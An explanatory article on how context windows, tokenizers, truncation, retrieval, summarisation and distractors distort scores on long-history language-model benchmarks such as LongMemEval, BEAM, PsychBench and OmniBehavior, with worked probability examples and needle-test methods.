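# Evaluating language models on very long histories: how context windows, retrieval and summarisation distort measured skill

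## What a score on a long history measures

Long-history evaluation tests language models on long records, such as months of conversation, a patient's hospital file or the log of an automated agent's own actions. The model receives all or part of the record, called the *history*, and then answers questions or carries on a task. A *grader*, either a person or a second model, scores the result. People read the score as a measure of a *target skill*, such as inferring a person's motives or reaching a diagnosis. This is mostly safe when the history is a page or two long. From around 100,000 characters (some fifty or sixty printed pages), the score also depends on whether the model received the relevant passage and on what other text came with it.

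### An old remark and a new request

A user who asks an assistant to suggest a morning routine may have mentioned weeks earlier, while talking about something else, that they work night shifts. A good answer depends on that remark, but nothing in the request points to it. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) uses a case like this to explain the difficulty and prints a complete test item of the same kind. A user asks how to tackle early signs of aging such as fine lines and uneven skin tone, and the model has to pick the best of four replies. The right one proposes a gentle chemical exfoliant, a peptide moisturiser and daily sunscreen, because this user prefers modern synthetic skincare to remedies from Ayurveda, the traditional medicine of India. The *evidence*, meaning the passage on which the correct answer depends, is an earlier message in which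 the user describes reaching for a serum in a frosted bottle and reflects on a lasting taste for modern formulations. A model that has this message and understands it will pick the right reply, but without the message it has one chance in four.

The item comes from *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated conversations in which users reveal most preferences in passing. A user asks for help polishing an email that happens to show their dining habits, and the question comes at the very end of the conversation. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) hides its evidence in much the same way. A simulated user asks for help with car insurance, for instance, but never announces the purchase of a new car. Because the evidence is deliberately indirect, answering such an item requires both finding the remark and working out what it implies.

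### Characters, tokens and windows

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which are common words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A model's *context window* is the most tokens it can take in for one response. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) counted 4.6 million characters and 1.2 million tokens in a collection of 609 English news articles, or 3.8 characters per token. For a collection of short invented facts, they put 10,000 characters at about 2,000 tokens, or five per token. The PersonaMem-v2 histories that Hayashi and Shin sampled have a nominal length of 32,000 tokens and average 156,594 characters, or 4.9 per token. At these ratios, 100,000 English characters are roughly 20,000 to 26,000 tokens.

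*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth of context windows from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to one million and even ten million. A window of 8,000 tokens holds at most 40,000 English characters, so at least 60% of a 100,000-character record does not fit, and the question and instructions leave even less room for it. The same record fills at most a fifth of a 128,000-token window and under 3% of a million-token one. Real records are often longer. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) used 100 patient timelines, each a series of hospital admissions. The timelines averaged about 35,000 tokens, and the longest reached 74,000. A 128,000-token window holds roughly half a million characters, and a million-token window holds four or five million.

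All of this holds only for English. Most tokenizers work on bytes and learn which byte sequences to treat as units from mostly English text. In the standard encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. A rare Chinese character can therefore take as many as three tokens, while a common two-character word may take only one. Chinese text averages roughly 0.6 to just over 1 token per character, depending on the tokenizer, so 100,000 Chinese characters can be anywhere from about 60,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, though they also carry far more content than 100,000 English letters. Scripts that are scarce in the training text, such as Burmese or Amharic, are usually tokenized less efficiently. It is safest to count tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test. Because tokenizers differ, Banerjee and colleagues, who compare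 models from several companies, set the lengths of their test documents in characters, so the same document has a somewhat different number of tokens for each model.

### Four ways to deliver a history

The *delivery method* is how the history reaches the model. There are four basic methods: the history can be given whole, truncated, retrieved in parts, or summarised. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) illustrates the differences with an example. In the third turn of a fifty-turn discussion of some code, a user writes "Please use type hints everywhere" (type hints are notes in a program that state what kind of value each variable holds). If the model receives the whole conversation, it gets the instruction word for word, along with everything else.

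Truncation chooses which part of the history to keep by position alone. An's version keeps the five most recent turns, so it drops the instruction. In *KnowMe-Bench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the opening and the latest stretch and drop the middle. Hayashi and Shin tried keeping only the beginning.

*Retrieval* adds a separate search step that selects parts of the history and passes only those on. Hayashi and Shin split every message into sentences, or pieces of at most 250 characters, and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. They rank the pieces by similarity to the user's request, add them from the top until the text reaches a fixed size, and put the chosen pieces back in their original order. Retrieval keeps the original wording of whatever the search finds. In summarisation, a model rewrites the history at shorter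 length. The summary in An's example is "the user prefers type hints", which omits the word "everywhere". *Compaction* is summarising the earlier part of a conversation or agent log that is still running, so that work can continue.

Working systems combine these methods in various ways. In one arrangement in the hospital study, a model extracts up to ten facts from each admission and the system then searches those facts, so summary is followed by retrieval. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, combine retrieved passages with the latest turns and a running sheet of notes. Any of these methods can be called "memory", so the word alone gives little information about how a system works.

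### From the history to the graded answer

Akinrele and colleagues supply a notation that keeps delivery apart from answering. Let H be the history and q the question. Then

E = C(q, H)  and  y = g(q, E)

where C is the delivery method, E the text that the model actually receives, g the model and y its answer. A ranking that lists scores by model credits g with something that belongs to the pair of C and g.

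It matters whether C uses the question q. Truncation does not use it, and summaries usually don't either, because a system normally writes them before the question is asked. Jiang and colleagues make this a rule for the memory they train, which a model updates chunk by chunk without seeing the question. Retrieval does use q, which is its great advantage but also a weakness when the request and the evidence share few words, as with the night shifts and the morning routine.

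The whole path runs through five stages:

history → delivered text → located evidence → inference → graded answer

An item from Banerjee and colleagues shows why locating and inferring should be treated as separate steps. Line 1,284 of a long text mentions that a character, Stuart, has been vegan for years, and the question asks which character cannot eat brandade. First, the line has to be in E. Second, the model has to pick out the line, even though it does not mention brandade. This step is *locating*, which many papers also call retrieval even though no separate search takes place. Third, the model has to infer that Stuart cannot eat brandade, because it contains fish and vegans do not eat fish. Finally, the grader has to accept "Stuart". *Access* covers the first two requirements, that the evidence is in the delivered text and that the model locates it there.

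A wrong answer does not show which step between the history and the answer failed. A right answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have guessed, so Banerjee and colleagues also have models cite the lines that support their answers. Very different inputs can also lead to the same result. Akinrele and colleagues print a question about why doctors held back a patient's Coumadin, a blood thinner, after a procedure. The full file, the most recent admissions, a retrieved excerpt and an extracted fact all mention the bleeding at the tube site, and the model answers correctly from each.

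### Construct-irrelevant variance

Long before language models, test theory had a name for this problem, *construct-irrelevant variance*, which means differences in score caused by something other than the target skill. Messick set out a framework for judging what test scores mean in *Validity* (1987), a report for the Educational Testing Service, and returned to it in a 1989 chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement*. Shepard, in *Evaluating Test Validity*, calls that chapter a landmark. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes tests contaminated by "excess reliable variance associated with other distinct constructs", where a construct is the ability or trait that a test is supposed to measure.

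Asking more questions reduces random noise, but a context window that is too short loses the same older remarks on every run. A thousand more questions of the same kind would therefore only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Messick distinguishes irrelevant difficulty from irrelevant easiness. His example of difficulty is a test of subject knowledge with heavy reading demands, on which poor readers score below what they know. Similarly, truncating a history lowers the score of a model that could have interpreted the missing remark. Easiness arises when extraneous clues let people answer correctly without the skill being tested. A multiple-choice question about a user has this fault if the right reply simply looks best. Hayashi and Shin found that two strong models answered about half of one early, home-made question set correctly without seeing the conversation, against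 25% by chance.

Effects of delivery are not always contamination, however. Messick calls the matter "tricky and contentious", and points out that skill in communicating mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader notion of mathematical power. Long histories present the same choice. LongMemEval tests an assistant's long-term memory, so a system that loses the remark about the car insurance has failed at what the test measures. KnowMe-Bench is meant to measure how well a model understands a person, so a lost passage gives no evidence about that understanding. Someone choosing between two finished companion products may care only about the combined result of C and g. The same score can support one of these conclusions well and another poorly, which is why Messick attaches validity to the interpretation of a score and not to the test.

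### The access formula

For the cases where delivery is a contamination, a little probability shows how large it can be. Suppose that for each question the evidence either is or is not in the delivered text. Then

score = P(delivered) × P(correct if delivered) + P(not delivered) × P(correct if not delivered)

This is only the rule for averaging over two cases, and it holds whatever the model or the test. As an illustration with invented numbers, take two models of equal skill. Each answers 0.80 of the questions correctly when it has the evidence and 0.25 when it does not, the latter being chance with four options. The first always receives the evidence:

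1.00 × 0.80 + 0.00 × 0.25 = 0.80

The second receives it for 45% of the questions:

0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.36 + 0.1375 ≈ 0.50

The two models' scores differ by thirty points, although the models are equally skilled. More skill could not close the gap, because the second model would score only 0.59 at this level of delivery even if it were right every time it had the evidence, and the first model scores 0.80. Low delivery also shrinks real differences in skill. A ten-point advantage in skill becomes four and a half points in the score, which a test of modest size may not detect.

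The figure of 0.45 is plausible. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected ten people's real conversations with an AI companion and measured how often the earlier message needed for a reply would fall inside a window of a given size. The share was 0.109 at 8,000 tokens, 0.453 at 128,000 and 1.000 at one million. With the invented skill values above, the formula gives scores of about 0.31, 0.50 and 0.80 for those shares.

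The formula's most serious limitation is that P(correct if delivered) combines locating the evidence with inference from it. The term therefore equals the target skill only for a model that never overlooks a passage in its input, and it can fall as the amount of irrelevant text around the evidence grows. Many questions also need more than one passage. Those in LongMemEval draw on as many as six sessions, so "delivered" has to mean that all the passages arrived. If each of six passages arrived independently 90% of the time, the complete set would arrive only 53% of the time. Questions whose evidence is delivered may also be atypical. A search step succeeds more often when the request resembles the evidence, and such questions may be easier to answer, so comparing accuracy on found and missed evidence within one run does not isolate the effect of delivery. Finally, some tests include questions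 that the history cannot answer, where the right response is to decline. These have no evidence to deliver, and a model that received nothing could do very well on them.

### How long the main benchmarks are

The five sets of histories below differ in length by a factor of several hundred.

| Benchmark | Source | What the history is | Length of one history | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2 | Jiang and colleagues | Simulated chats between a user and an assistant | Up to 32,000 tokens, or 128,000 with added filler | 5,000 |
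| LongMemEval-S | Wu and colleagues | Simulated chats mixed with unrelated sessions | About 115,000 tokens | 500 |
| BEAM | Tavakoli and colleagues | Simulated conversations that follow one storyline | 128,000, 500,000, one million or ten million tokens | 2,000 |
| RealCompanion | Behnam and colleagues | Real conversations with an AI companion over 36 to 120 days | 115 to 12,627 messages; all fit in one million tokens | 3,235, plus 1,533 chat replies |
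| KnowMe-Bench | Wu and colleagues | Long autobiographical narratives, including Proust's | 1.15, 1.30 and 1.76 million tokens | 2,580 |

Some benchmarks reach their length more naturally than others. PersonaMem-v2 grows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by adding dialogues about debugging code and solving mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with the user's preferences. LongMemEval-S places its evidence among sampled chats on other subjects, and the same procedure produces a larger version of about 1.5 million tokens. Tavakoli and colleagues object to histories stitched together from short sessions, because the abrupt changes of topic make the parts easy to tell apart. They generate each BEAM conversation from a plan with a timeline and a cast of friends and relatives, and use ten interlocking plans for a conversation of ten million tokens. Nobody planned the length of the histories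 in RealCompanion, where two of the ten people account for 73% of the messages.

A LongMemEval-S history just fits in a 128,000-token window, leaving about 13,000 tokens for instructions and an answer. The longer BEAM conversations do not fit, and all three KnowMe-Bench narratives are too long even for a million-token window.

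## When the history does not fit in the context window

A request that exceeds the context window fails unless it is shortened first. The provider's interface may return an error. The evaluator's code may cut or split the history, and chat applications and agent frameworks often condense it without reporting that they did. The way the history is shortened determines which questions the model can still answer.

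### Rejecting and cutting

If a model returns an error when a history is too long, the evaluator can see the failure but still has to decide how to score it. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, 40 of them about histories too long for the model, and the model answers 80% of the others correctly. If the evaluator counts the rejected questions as wrong, the score is 0.48. Leaving them out gives 0.80, but that figure describes only the shorter histories. Guessing at random on each rejected question gives 0.58 on average. An evaluator could report any of these figures as "accuracy".

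Most evaluators cut the history to fit. *L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of 508 long documents, cut the end of each input, so a model with a small window received only the beginning. This is a reasonable choice for a lecture or a contract, but in a running record it removes the newest events, so an old address or an abandoned prescription looks current. Cutting the start keeps the present state of affairs but loses any instruction that the user gave only once, at the outset. Cutting the middle, as KnowMe-Bench does, loses how the beginning of a life story led to its present.

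The effect of truncating a patient's history depends on which notes a question requires. *PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the records of 300 psychiatric patients from three Chinese hospitals. One sample question asks about a patient's mental state after the first session of electroconvulsive therapy, on the tenth day in hospital. If the patient stayed for two months and the model receives only the last two weeks of notes, the notes it needs are missing. Another question asks which blood value was too high in the latest examination but went unmentioned in the one before. The last two weeks may well contain both examinations, in which case truncation does no harm and removes older test results that the model doesn't need.

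Some questions cannot be answered reliably if any of the text is cut. An and colleagues included a few that ask how many words a story contains, or what follows from its longest sentence. Similarly, a model that sees half of a patient's file will report roughly half the medication changes when asked to count them. The model cannot tell that a text has been shortened unless the evaluator inserts a line saying so. This line takes only a few tokens and gives the model a reason to decline to answer.

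### Splitting and silent summarising

The evaluator can split the history into parts that fit, put the question to the model once per part, and then combine the answers. Splitting discards none of the history and suits questions that a single passage can settle, but it handles comparisons badly because both passages must be in the same part. With ten equal parts and two passages at random positions, this happens about one time in ten.

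Combining the answers is also difficult. When a question has only one relevant passage, nine of the ten parts contain nothing useful, and the model should decline to answer on each of them. If it wrongly answers on 5% of such parts, the chance that it declines on all nine is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. So in more than a third of cases, the final step has to choose between the correct answer and at least one invented one. The evaluator can reduce the problem by asking the model for relevant notes from each part, then asking it to answer from the collected notes, although this is a form of summarising.

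Many chat and agent programs also summarise older turns automatically when a conversation approaches the context limit. An evaluator who tests such a product sees no length error, and may report that the model handled a 500,000-token history when it received only a few pages summarising most of it. To detect this, the evaluator has to store the exact text that the software sent to the model with each question.

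### Room for instructions and answers

The history never gets the whole window. The model's output normally comes out of the same allowance as its input, and so do the instructions, the question and any worked examples:

room for history = window − reserved output − instructions, question and examples

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the model has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens but accepts at most 922,000 as input. The difference equals its output limit of 128,000 tokens. A model's reasoning usually counts toward its output limit too, so an evaluator cannot safely use that space for more history, even if the answer is a single letter.

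Reserving space for output matters far more in a small window. Wang and colleagues allowed every model up to 4,096 tokens of output, which is about 3% of a 128,000-token window but about half of an 8,000-token one. Their diagnosis prompt also contained a list of 77 disorders with their codes and, in some runs, a complete worked example from another patient. They used only one example because several would not have fit in some models' windows. The smallest windows therefore limited the prompts for all sixteen models, including one with a two-million-token window.

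The same calculation applies to benchmarks whose histories seem to fit. A LongMemEval-S history leaves only about 13,000 tokens free in a 128,000-token window, so a model that needs 16,000 tokens for reasoning will lose some of the history.

### The same characters, a different amount of text

Two models with the same advertised window may receive different amounts of text because their tokenizers differ. Suppose two models each have 120,000 tokens free for a history of 550,000 English characters. Model A's tokenizer averages 4.9 characters per token, so the history takes about 112,000 tokens and fits. Model B's tokenizer produces 30% more tokens from the same text, about 146,000, so the evaluator has to cut 18% of the history.

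This can reverse a ranking. Assume that the evidence is equally likely to lie anywhere, and that B is the more skilled model, with 0.85 correct when it has the evidence against 0.80 for A. Both score 0.25 without it. A then scores 0.80, and B scores

0.82 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.25 ≈ 0.74

The weaker model scores six points higher. These numbers are invented, but the 30% difference is no larger than the spread in the previous section's English collections, which ranged from 3.8 to 5 characters per token. The texts in those collections also differed, however.

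A published document length may not show whether the document fits in a model's context window, because different models' tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. An and colleagues measured their documents with the tokenizer of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, but also tested GPT-4 and Claude on them. The programs in their code-reading task average 31,575 Llama 2 tokens, which alone does not show whether such a program fits in the 32,000-token window of the GPT-4 version they used.

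Evaluators can defensibly give each model as much text as it can take, which tests the product a customer would buy, or give all models the same text, which comes closer to testing skill. An equal token limit does not quite give all models the same text, because tokenizers differ. In Chinese, a 32,000-token limit admits about 53,000 characters if the tokenizer uses 0.6 tokens per character, but only 32,000 if it uses one. A limit in characters avoids this.

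### L-Eval and an early reversal

L-Eval followed the first policy, with input limits from 2,000 to 100,000 tokens, and its 2023 results show most of the difficulties. The closed-ended tasks were exam-like questions with fixed answers. For a subset of the open-ended tasks (summaries and free answers), GPT-4 compared each model's output with that of GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k, so a score of 50% means the two models tied.

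| Model | Input limit (tokens) | Closed-ended average | Open-ended win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 32,000 | 73.1 | 54.2% |
| Claude 1.3-100k | 100,000 | 66.0 | 60.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k | 16,000 | 60.7 | 50% (baseline) |
| Vicuna 1.5-13b-16k | 16,000 | 43.5 | 34.1% |
| Llama 2-13b-chat | 4,000 | 39.0 | 42.4% |

GPT-4 leads on the closed-ended tasks, whose documents average between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, so it received nearly all of the text. Claude leads on the open-ended tasks, which include questions about books and film scripts that average 62,000 tokens, with the longest above 210,000. An and colleagues credit Claude's longer window, which is plausible, since GPT-4 could receive only about half of an average book. But the kind of task and the scoring method also changed, so the reversal alone does not prove that the window caused it.

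Comparisons within one model are more informative. The 4,000-token version of GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly lost to the 16,000-token version on the open-ended tasks, with a win rate of 39.8%. A larger input made little difference for two weaker open models. When the input grew from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, average scores on the closed-ended tasks rose from 34.7 to 36.0 for ChatGLM2-6b and from 26.4 to 27.6 for XGen-7b. Llama 2, cut to 4,000 tokens, beat every open model with a longer input on the open-ended tasks. A larger window lets a model see more evidence, but only some models used the extra text to give clearly better answers.

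### OmniBehavior: more history, no consistent gain

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniBehavior, the largest test of this kind on real human records. It uses three months of activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, covering the videos they watched, their searches, their purchases and their complaints to customer service. A model reads a user's profile and past behaviour and predicts the next action, such as whether the user will like a video, add flour to their shopping cart or write a comment.

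In the main ranking, every model had a 32,000-token window filled with the most recent behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the eleven models, at 44.55 overall. Three human annotators averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks, using a searchable display of the records. Chen and colleagues then varied the window from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens for the 66 users whose histories exceeded 128,000 tokens. Longer windows did not consistently improve the predictions. Their explanation is that current models accept very long inputs but still struggle to use them.

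Alternatively, the curve may be flat because behaviour from weeks ago contains little information about whether somebody will like the next video. In that case, even a perfectly competent reader of the history would produce the same curve.

The benchmark offers several pieces of evidence on whether older history helps, but none is decisive. Chen and colleagues removed each user's history or replaced it with another user's. For Qwen3-235B, the AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with 0.5 as pure luck) fell from 0.67 with the user's own history to 0.52 with none and 0.49 with another user's. A person's own history is clearly useful, but this does not show that its older part is, since a few recent days might account for the whole difference.

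They also traced 180 purchases and similar events back through the logs, and found that over 60% relied on cues more than three days old. In a worked example from the paper, the latest 48,000 tokens cover five days. At that rate, three days take about 29,000 tokens, which fits in the 32,000-token window but not the 16,000-token one. The finding is therefore a reason to expect a gain at the short end of the range, but much weaker evidence for a gain from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The analysis also works backwards from purchases. Many people watch phone reviews and never buy a phone, so a cue that precedes most purchases may still be a weak predictor. People also plan purchases in a way that they rarely plan likes, so the finding may not extend to likes.

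The worked example, which seems to concern a purchase of phone accessories, supports the opposite conclusion. The last five days show only idle browsing. Earlier text adds a search for the phone model and 24 minutes in a related livestream, and the oldest text adds price checks and a question about accessory compatibility.

| Window | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | wrong | right | wrong |
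| 64,000 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 96,000 | right | right | right |
| 128,000 | right | right | wrong |

Haiku needed the older text and GPT-5.2 did not. Qwen's failure at 128,000 tokens is the most interesting result, because the added text pointed towards the correct answer and the prediction still got worse. Chen and colleagues' explanation predicts this. They chose this single case as an illustration, but they also report that Haiku continued to benefit from longer contexts more generally. If the older behaviour carried no signal, a model could benefit from it only by luck.

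A comparison of delivery methods also suggests that older behaviour carries some predictive signal. On the yes-or-no predictions, Qwen3-235B averaged 21.13 with only recent behaviour, 24.27 with a smaller model's running summaries of the full history, and 20.38 with a search for relevant past events. The summaries may have helped because they included older behaviour, but they also shortened everything else, so the gain could come from tidier input.

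The strong form of the rival explanation looks wrong, but a weaker form, in which old behaviour adds a little for some predictions and nothing for most, remains quite possible. Chen and colleagues could test this better with the material they already have, by keeping the latest 16,000 tokens and adding only the older cues that they traced for each purchase. If predictions improved much more than they do with the full 128,000 tokens, the models were failing to find or use those cues in the longer history, whereas little change would mean the cues had little predictive value.

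### PsychBench: why groups of models cannot isolate the window

Wang and colleagues sorted models by window size into groups of 8,000, 32,000, 128,000 and more than 128,000 tokens, and compared the groups on psychiatric tasks. The study dates from 2025 and covers models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its scores do not describe current systems. Its design still matters because others may copy it.

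In diagnosis, the 8,000-token group got steadily worse as the patient information grew longer, while the other groups first declined and then recovered beyond about 6,000 Chinese words. In medication advice, every group declined with length. On multiple-choice questions about the full hospital course, models with long windows had no clear advantage and were sometimes worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that the techniques for extending windows may impair reasoning.

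The difficulty is that the groups consist of different models. Averaging the overall scores from the runs with one worked example gives the following:

| Window | Models and overall scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | ERNIE-4 80.5, GPT-4 75.8, Qwen-max 64.8, Spark4-Ultra 47.5 | 67.2 |
| 32,000 | Hunyuan-pro 80.0, Yi-large 79.2, Doubao-pro 78.6, Moonshot 73.4, Baichuan4 71.4 | 76.5 |
| 128,000 | DeepSeek 78.6, GPT-4o-mini 71.6, GLM-4 67.9 | 72.7 |
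| Over 128,000 | MiniMax 80.8, Gemini 1.5 Pro 68.5, Hunyuan-lite 61.9 | 70.4 |

The group with the smallest window, 8,000 tokens, ranks last only because of one weak model, Spark4-Ultra. Without it, the group's mean rises to 73.7 and the group ranks second. Tencent's Hunyuan-lite has eight times the window of Hunyuan-pro but scores 18 points lower, presumably because it is the light version. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with two million tokens, ranked twelfth of sixteen, while ERNIE-4, with 8,000, ranked second. Developer, model size, training data and tokenizer all vary along with the window, and with three to five models in a group these differences do not average out.

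The length of the records supports the same conclusion. Inputs of several thousand Chinese words fit in 32,000 tokens, so the differences among the three larger groups can hardly come from text that did not fit. The limit could matter only in the 8,000-token group. With half the window set aside for output, about 4,000 tokens remain, enough for perhaps 4,000 to 6,700 Chinese characters, and the longest inputs were probably at or over this limit. Wang and colleagues also found that the 8,000-token models answered multiple-choice questions more accurately when the answer appeared later in the record, and suggest that a short window helps a model to focus. Software that dropped the start of the record would produce the same pattern, and checking the text each model received would show whether this happened.

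A cleaner design holds the model fixed and caps its input at several lengths, as Chen and colleagues did and as L-Eval did for a few models. A change in score then has far fewer possible causes, though evaluators can't use this design to decide which product to buy.

### Current windows and the histories that exceed them

Leading models now accept about a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra takes 922,000 tokens of input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for that model, released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* now recommends its successor, Fable 5.2, for the same demanding work. Windows can differ widely within one company's range. For an earlier line-up, Anthropic listed one million tokens for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and 200,000 or more for all its other models. An evaluator who switches to a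 cheaper model may therefore cut the available history to a fifth without changing the test.

Many histories that were too long for context windows in 2023 fit in a window of one million tokens. Of the benchmarks in the previous section, RealCompanion and LongMemEval-S fit, but the larger LongMemEval and KnowMe-Bench do not. BEAM's one-million-token conversations exceed GPT-6 Astra's input limit, and they would fill a window of exactly one million tokens, leaving no room for a question or an answer. BEAM's longest conversations, at ten million tokens, are nearly eleven times GPT-6 Astra's input limit.

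Real records can be as long as the synthetic ones. The busiest Kuaishou users in OmniBehavior performed more than 100,000 actions in three months. Chen and colleagues describe each action with its time, the title of the video or product and the user's reaction, so 50 tokens per action is a conservative guess. At that rate, one such user's three-month history exceeds five million tokens.

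## Reading errors inside the window

A model can misread a history that fits comfortably in its context window. In *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models, Hong, Troynikov and Huber gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chat history from LongMemEval and asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. The model answered that the history did not contain both dates, although it did.

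The way models process text suggests why this happens. For each token that a model produces, its attention layers give every earlier token a relevance score and turn the scores into weights that add up to one. A token's weight is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Take invented scores of 14 for the evidence, 0 for an unrelated token and 13 for a token from a passage that resembles the evidence:

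| Other text in the window | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 25,000 unrelated tokens | 0.98 |
| 500,000 unrelated tokens | 0.71 |
| 25,000 unrelated tokens and one similar token | 0.72 |
| 25,000 unrelated tokens and four similar tokens | 0.40 |

In this toy calculation, one lookalike does about as much harm as 475,000 extra tokens of irrelevant text, which shows how the content of the surrounding text can matter more than its amount. The figures do not predict any real model's accuracy, because real models have many layers with many sets of weights, and training can sharpen the scores.

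### How a needle test works

Most evidence on reading errors comes from needle tests, which Greg Kamradt popularised in 2023 under the name "needle in a haystack". The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a long filler text, the haystack. Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham.
2. Write one sentence, the needle, and a question that only this sentence answers. Kamradt's needle recommended eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park on a sunny day, and his question asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco.
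3. Cut the filler to the length under test and insert the needle at a chosen depth.
4. Put the question to the model and grade the answer.
5. Repeat with other lengths and depths, then average.

Hong and colleagues tested eight input lengths and eleven needle depths, giving 88 prompts for each combination of needle, filler topic and filler arrangement. Their needle experiments took 194,480 model calls. They also searched the filler for passages close to each question and read the top ten to make sure none answered it. Without this check, a model that found a legitimate answer in the filler would be marked wrong.

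Leading models have scored close to 100% on the original test for some time, but the test is easy in several ways. The question repeats the needle's words, so a word processor's search function could find the sentence. The needle is a tip about a park, and nothing else in the surrounding essays about start-ups resembles it. The question states exactly what to look for, and the model only has to copy the answer. The first section's example, in which a user mentions night shifts and later asks for a morning routine, has none of these advantages.

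Adding more needles lowers scores even when the style of the test stays the same. CodingFleet, a blog that compiles published results, lists scores on the NIAH-2 test at one million tokens. Between one needle and eight, GPT-5.5 falls from 96% to 74%, Claude Opus 4.7 from 89% to 56%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 78% to 41%. If a model must find all eight needles to earn a point, much of the drop comes from multiplying the chances of finding each one, as with questions that need six passages. For GPT-5.5, 0.96⁸ is about 0.72.

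Other questions are about what a history leaves out. A doctor may want to know whether a patient ever reported chest pain, and if the answer is no, there is no relevant passage for the model to find. AbsenceBench (2025) tests whether models notice that a piece of text is missing, and Hong and colleagues cite it as another task on which longer inputs lower performance.

### Position of the evidence

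*Lost in the Middle*, which Nelson Liu and colleagues first posted in 2023, made position the best-known cause of reading errors. They gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that document appeared in the list. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lower in between. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle. With 20 or 30 documents, its lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it scored with no documents.

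The middle effect has since weakened for single passages. Hong and colleagues found no notable variation across their eleven needle positions. Tian and colleagues (2025) found most current models robust to the effect, but saw a clear bias when a question needed several passages that were far apart. This bias matters more for long histories, where a typical question compares what somebody said in March with what they said in October.

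Position still matters when a model has to reproduce a long text. In another Chroma experiment, models had to copy up to 10,000 repetitions of a word with one odd word among them (such as "apples" in a run of "apple"). Every model got worse as the run grew, and models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the beginning. Asking a model for a complete, ordered list of a patient's medication changes is closer to this task than to a needle test.

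In a chronological record, an event's position depends on its date. A model that neglects the middle of its input will therefore tend to miss events from the months recorded there, and an evaluator may mistake this for a failure to understand how the person changed. Evaluators can check for this with synthetic histories by placing the same evidence in different months and comparing the results. They can't do this with a real patient's file, because moving a hospital admission would falsify it.

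### Distractors and the surrounding text

For their distractor experiment, Hong and colleagues picked a needle that models usually find. It gives the best writing tip the narrator got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. They then wrote four *distractors*, sentences that resemble the evidence but don't support the answer. One gives a college professor's best tip, one the college classmate's worst advice, one a high school classmate's tip, and one a college classmate's tip that the narrator no longer believes in.

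One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. Some distractors did more harm than others. In one pairing of needle and filler, most of the wrong answers came from the "worst advice" and "high school" sentences, each of which differs from the needle in one detail that is easy to miss.

When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A test that marks both replies as wrong hides this difference, which matters a great deal to a clinic.

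Long personal histories contain many natural distractors, because people's opinions and prescriptions change. For example, a model can easily mistake a patient's previous dose for the current one. Unrelated filler, such as the coding dialogues that lengthen PersonaMem-v2, contains few such distractors and probably makes reading long histories look easier than it is.

The type of filler has effects that are harder to explain. When the filler was Paul Graham's essays, models found needles about computer science papers more easily than needles about writing, which blend in with the essays. When the filler was papers, the needle's topic made almost no difference. Two topics are too few to establish a general rule. More surprisingly, all 18 models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the filler's sentences into random order than when the essays kept their logical flow. The toy calculation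 gives no reason to expect this, since shuffling leaves the number of unrelated tokens unchanged, and Hong and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. If the result extends to conversations, a history stitched together from random fragments would be easier for models to read than a real one of the same length.

### Little overlap between question and evidence

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removes the words that the question shares with the needle. One question is "Which character has been to Helsinki?", and the needle mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki and make the connection while reading. GPT-4o scored 99.3% when the surrounding text was short and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

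Hong and colleagues object that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs need outside knowledge of this sort, so the test measures knowledge along with matching. This is a fair objection to a single score, but a much weaker one to the drop in scores on longer texts, because GPT-4o's near-perfect result on short texts shows that it had the knowledge.

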